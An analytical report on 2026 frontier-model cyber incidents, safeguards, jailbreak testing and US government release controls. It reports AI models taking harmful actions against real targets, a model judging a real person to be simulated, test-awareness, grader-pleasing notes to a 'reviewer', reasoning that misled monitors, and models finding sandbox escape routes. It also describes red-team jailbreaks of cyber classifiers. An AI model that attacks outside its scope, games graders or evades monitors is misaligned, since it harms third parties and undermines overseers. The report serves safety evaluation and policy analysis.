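The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret because these models often noted that they might be in a test of their behavior, and a model that suspects this may behave better than it otherwise would. Mythos 5 noted this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more alignment exercises (training in acting as intended) reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The improvement looks real, but its size depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's own simulation of a task with no legitimate solution,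 Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

Astra's result could overstate the danger, because the model might be more careful with a real target. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. However, Mythos 5 also wrote that its target was simulated, when the target was a real person.

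Even a low rate of attempted attacks matters, because testers repeat these evaluations thousands of times. If Mythos 5.1 had a 0.3% chance of attempting an attack in each run, the chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 independent runs would be about 95%. AISI designed its scenarios to bring out this behavior, so the rate in ordinary tests may be much lower.

### What a review beforehand can catch

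A lab can also examine a model before giving it access to real systems. In February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use. According to the system card, Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's internal infrastructure.

The one-day review was a sensible precaution, but it was very short. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a single run could have taken up the whole review. Anthropic later saw Mythos Preview act recklessly, for example by searching for users' login details.

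The company also discovered a training error that makes such reviews harder to trust. Labs try not to reward or penalize a model for its written reasoning, because this could teach it to hide what it is doing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that a fraction of its training runs accidentally did this. Basckeira's *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously* reports that, according to Anthropic's alignment risk update, the error affected about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. Nobody has shown that the model learned to hide anything as a result, but a reviewer who relies on its written reasoning has to allow for it.

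Watching a model during training can catch problems that a one-day review would miss. In February, Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The company took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders instead of doing the work.

Longer reviews also miss misbehavior if they don't test the situation that triggers it. Anthropic saw no sign in its pre-release checks of misbehavior as severe as Mythos 5's. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave conflicting signs of whether it was real or simulated. It has now added one, and expects that other gaps remain.

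### What testers have changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that AISI could resume most of its work, with tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each test and new checks on test design. Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some of their work to add protections.

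Isolation is now the first safeguard. Anthropic asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the models off the internet by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to break out of the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real test begins. OpenAI moved its frontier training and evaluation into offline environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate, which is a good reason to have several barriers.

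Monitoring has moved from reviewing records afterwards to stopping agents as they act. Anthropic's new system blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A model's reasoning can mislead monitors that rely on it. When Anthropic tried new monitors that review records after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its targets as simulated. The company's live blocking system reliably caught such behavior, and Fable 5's ordinary cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

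To use a model with its safeguards switched off, Anthropic's partners must now isolate and monitor it, and confirm that each task has a solution, since agents often look for forbidden routes when there isn't one. They must also state what the model may and may not touch, using instructions rather than descriptions. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the description "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to treat whatever it finds online as part of the simulation.

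Some specialists think complete isolation goes too far, because a test has to come as close as possible to a real threat to measure what a model can do (The Next Web, 2026). This is a fair point, and simulations are an imperfect substitute when models can recognize them. But slightly underestimating a model's skill is usually a smaller problem than an attack on someone outside the test. As a compromise, Anthropic considers internet access case by case, depending on whether the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its assigned scope.

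This approach is harder to apply to the defenders in a staged release. An evaluator can disconnect a practice network, but a hospital's security team may need the model to examine systems in use. On August 31, almost five months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic said it was still developing rules for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

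## How does a lab decide that safeguards are good enough to widen access?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a model slightly stronger than Claude Mythos Preview for general use. Nine weeks earlier, it had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The new model would be at least as dangerous without protections, but Anthropic released it because it believed its safeguards had become strong enough.

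The model comes in two versions with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 is open to everyone and has classifiers that block dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and at first only Project Glasswing's members could use it. Anyone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards gets a model that is much better at writing exploits than Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's best generally available model. In the system card for the pair, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88% of attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8.

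Anthropic added the new protections even though no policy required them. Its legal compliance framework has two tiers for cyberattacks, and Mythos 5 fell into the lower one, which covers models that still depend on people to complete large operations. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the protections by moving staff from other teams.

### How Fable 5 blocks requests

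The cyber classifiers work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model reviews it along with the probe's output to determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained this system on harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated attackers generated. The company gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it considers those the most likely route to widespread abuse.

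On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead, and the user gets a notice. This is much better than a refusal for a student whose question about encryption triggers the classifier by mistake. An attacker gets nothing they couldn't have got by using Opus 4.8 directly. Other classifiers reroute requests in the same way for biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by distillation, and work on building rival frontier models.

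Blocking everything related to security would make the model useless for ordinary programming, so Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted people |
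| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, investigating a break-in | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks much of the third category. Its classifiers let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, and Anthropic calls this the safety margin. The margin catches some dangerous requests that look almost harmless. It also limits what a weak jailbreak can reach, because a wording that shifts the boundary slightly may only unlock work that Anthropic had blocked out of caution. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

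Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, to catch attacks that the classifiers miss. Its staff can also use the data to investigate new jailbreaks and find harmless requests that the classifiers block. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it. The 30-day limit is a compromise with customers' privacy, and an attacker could get around it by spreading an attack over a longer period.

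### The evidence for release

Anthropic first tested the classifiers against users who don't try to hide what they are doing. Fable 5 made no progress on the cyber tests when it was set to block requests instead of passing them on. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. This took an average of 27 turns, so the model could sometimes do early work on a problem before being flagged.

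Real attackers will try to hide their purpose, so Anthropic also had people and programs try to get past the safeguards. It gave them realistic tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a system. Models at the level of Opus 4.6 could usually do all of these tasks, so a failed attempt would be due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. The table shows the main results Anthropic published.

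| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | Exploited a Firefox flaw and did some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
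| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |

Anthropic's launch announcement mentions "over 1,000 hours" of testing without a universal jailbreak. Participants spent most of that time attacking Opus 4.8, which was protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe. They couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, though paying customers can do both. Anthropic acknowledges these limits. The 5% result is more informative because Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind and break a task into pieces. The same attacker completed 57% of the tasks on Opus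 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards.

UK AISI found the most serious weakness. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, they had extended it to tasks where the model acts as an agent, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not yet reliably get the model to complete a long attack, but they were still improving the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

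So the absence of a universal jailbreak at launch was a limited success. A single answer is less useful to a criminal than an agent that does the whole job, but someone who already knows how to hack could make good use of a few answers. AISI also warned against using its two-day test to compare Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in that short time.

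Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though it never claimed they were unbreakable. It wanted any remaining jailbreaks to take enough time and resources that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. The results are roughly consistent with that standard. They also show how much the safeguards depend on what happens after release, because several days is not long for a criminal group that hopes to extort millions of dollars. Anthropic hosts the model, so it can update the classifiers for every user at once, but only after it learns of the problem. Criminals have every reason to hide the jailbreaks they find, unlike the bounty hunters Anthropic pays to report them.

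Safeguards that withstand every test may still have jailbreaks that nobody has found. Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and each hour has the same chance of producing one. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result rules out only rates above about three per 1,000 hours. After release, 1,000 people trying for an hour a day would put in that many hours daily, and the test result doesn't rule out their finding one on the first day. Finding one could be far harder than that, and skilled testers may learn more in an hour than amateurs do in a week.

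### What false alarms cost

Labs could make a classifier catch more attacks by having it block more requests, but harmful requests are rare, so most of the blocked requests could be harmless. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier misses 1% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It lets 10 harmful requests through and blocks 49,950 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are false alarms.

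Now suppose the lab enlarges the safety margin, so that the classifier misses only 0.5% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 10% of harmless ones. It blocks five more harmful requests and 49,950 more harmless ones, or nearly 10,000 extra false alarms for each additional harmful request. That would not be worthwhile if the five requests were for phishing emails, but it might be if one of them would have produced a way into thousands of hospital networks. The size of the margin therefore depends on how much harm the worst request could cause, which is why Anthropic could defend a larger margin for Fable 5 than for weaker models.

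The ten requests that get through matter more if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the lab closes the account after ten blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. Monitoring can therefore reduce misuse more than a small improvement in the classifier, provided the attacker can't buy another account.

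The 5% in this example is not Fable 5's false-alarm rate. Anthropic said that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but The Hacker News (2026) points out that this includes correct blocks. A session can also contain many requests. The figure is an upper limit on the average share of sessions that the fallback disrupts. It is a poor guide to how often particular groups are blocked, since a security engineer may see a block every day and someone who writes recipes may never see one.

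Later figures give a better idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic published a comparison of the pair's next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos because of its cyber safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

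At first, Anthropic had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialized models did. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut the number of biology questions passed to Opus 4.8 by about 85%. The update helped people who wanted to understand their symptoms or lab results, which suggests that many of the original blocks had not prevented any harm.

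Mowshowitz defends the cautious launch in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that users who complained about the blocks were comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5, which they were never going to get. Their realistic alternative was Opus 4.8 for every request, and Fable 5 was better than that even if it handed 5% of their work to Opus. This argument is good for most customers but much weaker for defenders, because Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The public release gave defenders better help with programming but hardly any more help with finding flaws.

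### The Amazon finding

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded to their report with an export control order. Anthropic took both models offline, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic named, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had unlocked only routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

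It trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic.

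The 99% figure measures how well the classifier handles one technique that Anthropic had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle the next one. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. If Anthropic was right that any attacker could get the same results from Haiku 4.5, the extra blocks prevented almost no harm and inconvenienced many programmers. They make more sense as a way to reassure the government that Anthropic could fix a reported problem quickly.

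### How serious is a jailbreak?

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on what counts as a serious jailbreak. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such a dispute can go on indefinitely if one side counts any answer the model should have refused and the other counts only help with a real attack.

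Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, with feedback from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It asks four questions, which can be applied to the Amazon finding:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon finding scores zero.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. It worked on several vulnerabilities, so it would probably score above zero, though far below a universal jailbreak.
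- Ease of weaponization is how much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Anthropic has not published enough about the technique for outsiders to judge.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. The score should be low as long as the people who know it keep it confidential.

Anthropic adds the scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak produced one devastating exploit. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0, as it would be for the Amazon finding.

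A shared scale would help a lab decide which of fifty reports to deal with first. Anthropic also set up a program for researchers to submit jailbreaks and planned a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But the company wrote this draft while defending its own model, and the first criterion lets a lab dismiss a finding completely. An outside body should check that score, particularly when the finding concerns the lab's own product.

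### Does only added risk count?

The zero for capability gain reflects the idea that a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so finding it would score zero.

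There are good reasons to take other available models into account. If criminals can already find a flaw with a cheap public model, stopping Fable 5 from finding it mostly hurts the people who want to fix it. A rule that ignored other models would also push labs to block trivial things, which would cause more false alarms.

But this comparison is easy to get wrong, because once someone has found a vulnerability, testers know which program to examine and when to stop. A weaker model can then find it more easily than if it had to find it first among thousands of programs. Anthropic did not say how much guidance it gave the weaker models, so its result shows that they could do the work, but perhaps not that an attacker using them would have succeeded.

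Asking only whether a model can do a task also hides differences in reliability. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 can both write a full exploit in the Firefox test, but Opus succeeds about one time in eleven and Mythos nearly nine times in ten. That difference would matter a great deal to an attacker who has to check every failed attempt. Anthropic's scale partly accounts for this, because a jailbreak that produces many useless answers gets a lower score for capability gain. The models used for comparison should be judged on reliability too.

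The biggest problem is that the baseline moves. Suppose each new model makes attackers 10% more effective than the last, and every lab considers 10% too little to worry about. After ten releases, attackers are about 2.6 times as effective. Labs also help set the baseline with their own releases. Five of the eight models Anthropic listed as able to produce the exploit demonstration were its own. A company shouldn't be able to excuse a new risk by pointing to a model it released a few months earlier. In this case, however, the other three models came from OpenAI and Moonshot, so Anthropic could not have removed the ability by withdrawing its own.

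Fable 5's fallback, which sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, relies on the same reasoning. It adds no risk only because Opus 4.8 is already public, so if releasing Opus 4.8 was a mistake, the fallback repeats that mistake. Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete more than half of the test tasks.

Added risk is therefore useful for ranking jailbreaks, but it isn't enough on its own to decide on a release. A lab could also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do with the models available in January 2026. If the total increase in risk since then is large, it shouldn't matter that the latest model added little.

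A jailbreak that unlocks nothing dangerous can still reveal a weakness in the classifier. Anthropic says the technique Amazon reported exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos-class models apart, but a better variant might. That possibility is a reason to fix even some CJS-0 findings.

### OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-5.4 and Astra

OpenAI justified offering GPT-5.4 to everyone by saying it had the strong safeguards required for a High cyber rating. OpenAI had assigned that rating as a precaution, so attackers might not have gained much if the safeguards had failed.

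OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, so much more depended on its safeguards. OpenAI's main published evidence for them was that the standard version scored 2.4% on exploit-writing tasks, compared with 92% for the version given to verified defenders.

That gap shows that permissions greatly change what the model will do, but not how long a skilled attacker would need to get from 2.4% to something closer to 92%. Anthropic's 5% comes from a harder test than the 2.4%, because it used an automated attacker that could rewind and try again. A lab needs one number for ordinary users and another for people trying to get around the safeguards.

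The companies also limit risk differently. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 would be roughly as good at cyber work as Opus 4.8, so it could use an existing public model as its reference. OpenAI defended Astra by limiting specific functions. Anthropic's approach makes it easier to say what the public is getting, but it works only while the older model is safe enough to sell. Neither company's standard is precise. Reasonable people could disagree about whether safeguards are "strong", or whether a jailbreak that took a government team about two days shows they failed to last "several days".

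### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has kept releasing its strongest models in pairs. Fable 5.1 became generally available on September 1, while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The 5.2 versions followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on Fable and an application process for organizations that want Mythos. Access has widened since June because Fable's biology classifiers block fewer harmless questions and more people can apply to use a version without some of the blocks.

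As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but it expected people to find narrower ones. In Anthropic's later attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful break ran on the fallback model, paddo reports. This suggests that the classifiers kept attackers away from the stronger model, but the fallback needs as much attention as the model it protects. If a lab replaces the fallback with a more capable model, blocked attackers will get access to that model too.

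Outsiders still can't tell in advance what result would make Anthropic hold a model back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks the company usually decides well, but complains that it gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". For example, he agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but wants to know what score would have reached it. Anthropic could answer the same question for safeguards by stating, before the next release, how many days a named outside team must search without finding a universal jailbreak, and what it will do if that team is still making progress on launch day.

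## What happens when a government controls the release?

In June 2026 the US government twice changed a lab's plans for releasing a model. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government ordered it to cut off foreign users of both models. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom officials had approved. President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that called for a voluntary review system, but agencies were still designing it.

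### The executive order of June 2

Some government testing was already routine. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

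The White House seemed ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May, then abruptly postponed it, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports. Under the final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to produce two things:

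- A classified set of tests for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials.
- A voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

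Under the order, the government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to other trusted partners, not before public release, as news reports usually say. The government therefore gets its own stage before the first restricted testers, and the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

The order does not authorize mandatory licenses or permits for releasing a model. It covers only hacking, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at cyberattacks would not be covered. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few such organizations had access to Mythos in April.

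The order doesn't mention CAISI, and Commerce is only one of the departments the lead agencies must consult. The NSA has more expertise in hacking, but it also uses software flaws for spying, so it has its own reasons to want a powerful model before defenders get it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order.

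### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The directive applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

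The letter was an export control directive. Export controls restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and US rules can also treat giving it to a foreigner inside the country as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model.

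The directive didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The company said the letter cited national security authorities but gave no specifics, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later confirmed that the directive came after the government learned of the Amazon finding.

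Officials had also been worried about Mythos since April. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought there was some truth in the warning. The earlier worry helps explain why officials reacted strongly to news of a jailbreak, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak was serious.

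Politics may also have played a part. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk and that Amodei had a more contentious relationship with the administration than other AI executives did. But nobody has published evidence that this caused the directive, and two weeks later the administration also slowed OpenAI.

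On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed unavailable. Mythos 5 is the version with fewer safeguards, so officials may have been judging the users rather than the models. They could check a short list of American organizations but not everyone with a Claude account.

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an improved classifier and promised to give government partners early access to important new models and their safeguards, warn officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for government research.

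Some earlier users of Mythos 5 did not regain access when the controls were lifted. On July 9, only a narrow set of American organizations had the model, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over the remaining members of Project Glasswing, including the foreign ones, so the government kept influence over access after its formal order ended.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

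OpenAI showed the government its plans and the new model's capabilities before launch. On June 26, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting the release with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. About 20 customers took part. The government approved them one by one, according to The Next Web (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

Sol had a High cyber rating, and OpenAI's own policy did not require a list like this for models with that rating. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Sol crossed the company's High risk threshold but not the higher one, Critical, although some news reports said it did not cross the risk threshold.

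OpenAI gave two reasons in its announcement for the limited start. The government had requested it, and OpenAI was itself uncertain because benchmarks can't cover every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI might therefore have phased the release anyway, but probably without officials approving each customer. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the process because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

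CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. He also said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were involved. The administration then approved a broad release, and OpenAI began offering Sol to the public on July 9. The approval seems to have left no lasting limit on who could use the standard model.

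Quartz also reports that Altman confirmed continuing talks about the government taking a stake in OpenAI. A stake would create a serious conflict of interest, because the government would profit from the releases it approved and from any restrictions it placed on OpenAI's competitors.

### Was the recall justified?

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial product, and that recalls on that basis would essentially stop new releases if applied to every lab. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is strong because nobody knows how to build safeguards that resist all narrow jailbreaks, so every frontier model would violate a rule against them.

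Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works at the AI security company Corridor, went further, telling reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models also supports this finding.

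Officials lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked the technique Amazon reported, which suggests that this technique was the main problem. They may have known something that Stamos did not, but if they had a larger concern, they settled it in 18 days.

The government's best defense is that it had to act before it knew how serious the problem was. Anthropic had warned that a model this good at hacking would be dangerous without protections, and a large company had found a way around them. Anthropic could switch the model back on if the concern proved unfounded, but nobody could undo attacks made with it. This argument would easily justify a pause of a few days, but it is weaker for an 18-day restriction, especially one based on nationality. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, and the directive would have left Americans with full access if Anthropic had been able to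 verify users' nationality.

US officials worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not prevent the recall either. According to Anthropic, CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, thought highly of the safeguards that prompted the department's order. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account because CAISI's public reports were on hold.

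Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Her objection is slightly unfair in Anthropic's case, because Commerce used an existing legal power. It fits OpenAI's case better, because OpenAI limited Sol in response to a government request. The government had forced a competitor's model off the market two weeks earlier, so few companies would have felt free to refuse.

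### Nationality checks and recalls

The labs had not built their identity checks for an order like this. A driver's license helps show who someone is, but it usually doesn't show their citizenship. Most of Fable 5's users had never needed individual approval.

Business customers are harder still to screen by nationality, because their software often sends the requests. Suppose a hospital chain in Ohio uses Fable 5 in a program that summarizes medical research. Anthropic can see the hospital's account, but not whether the person reading the summary is Canadian. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which of their internal tools and automated agents could reach the models, and which foreign employees or contractors could use those tools.

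A lab could prepare for the next such order by collecting proof of citizenship from all its customers and making businesses vouch for their staff. This would be expensive and intrusive, and it would not stop foreign intelligence services, the users it most needs to keep out. Resellers already run thousands of accounts under false names, so an intelligence service could probably buy or steal an American account. A nationality rule is easier to enforce on a short access list, like the one for Mythos 5, though American companies employ foreigners too.

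On the day the letter arrived, Anthropic announced that it was removing access. The recall affected people who had done nothing wrong, since by Anthropic's account it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products lost it without warning. They could switch to Opus 4.8, but Greenberg Traurig pointed out that they might first need to check their data rules and their promises to customers.

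OpenAI's customers faced less disruption because the delay came before launch. The public got Sol 13 days after the preview began, and by then hardly anyone had built anything on it that could break. Dealing with government doubts before a launch disrupts customers much less than doing so afterward, which is a good argument for the kind of review Trump ordered on June 2.

Such a review covers only part of the danger. A research model that OpenAI had not released carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, which began the day after Sol's public release. The order gives the government early access to models that developers plan to share with others, but doesn't set rules for how labs test them internally.

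### A framework the public can't read

A White House official said on August 3 that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by their deadline. The official did not immediately explain how the government would measure models' hacking ability or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) lists what the framework should contain, including rules for protecting a lab's secrets during government access and a list of trusted partners.

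The next day, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House decided to share the details only with companies that take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

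There is a decent case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass, or to fail convincingly. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners. A water company can't show that it qualifies for early access if it doesn't know the criteria. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so the White House could publish most of the framework.

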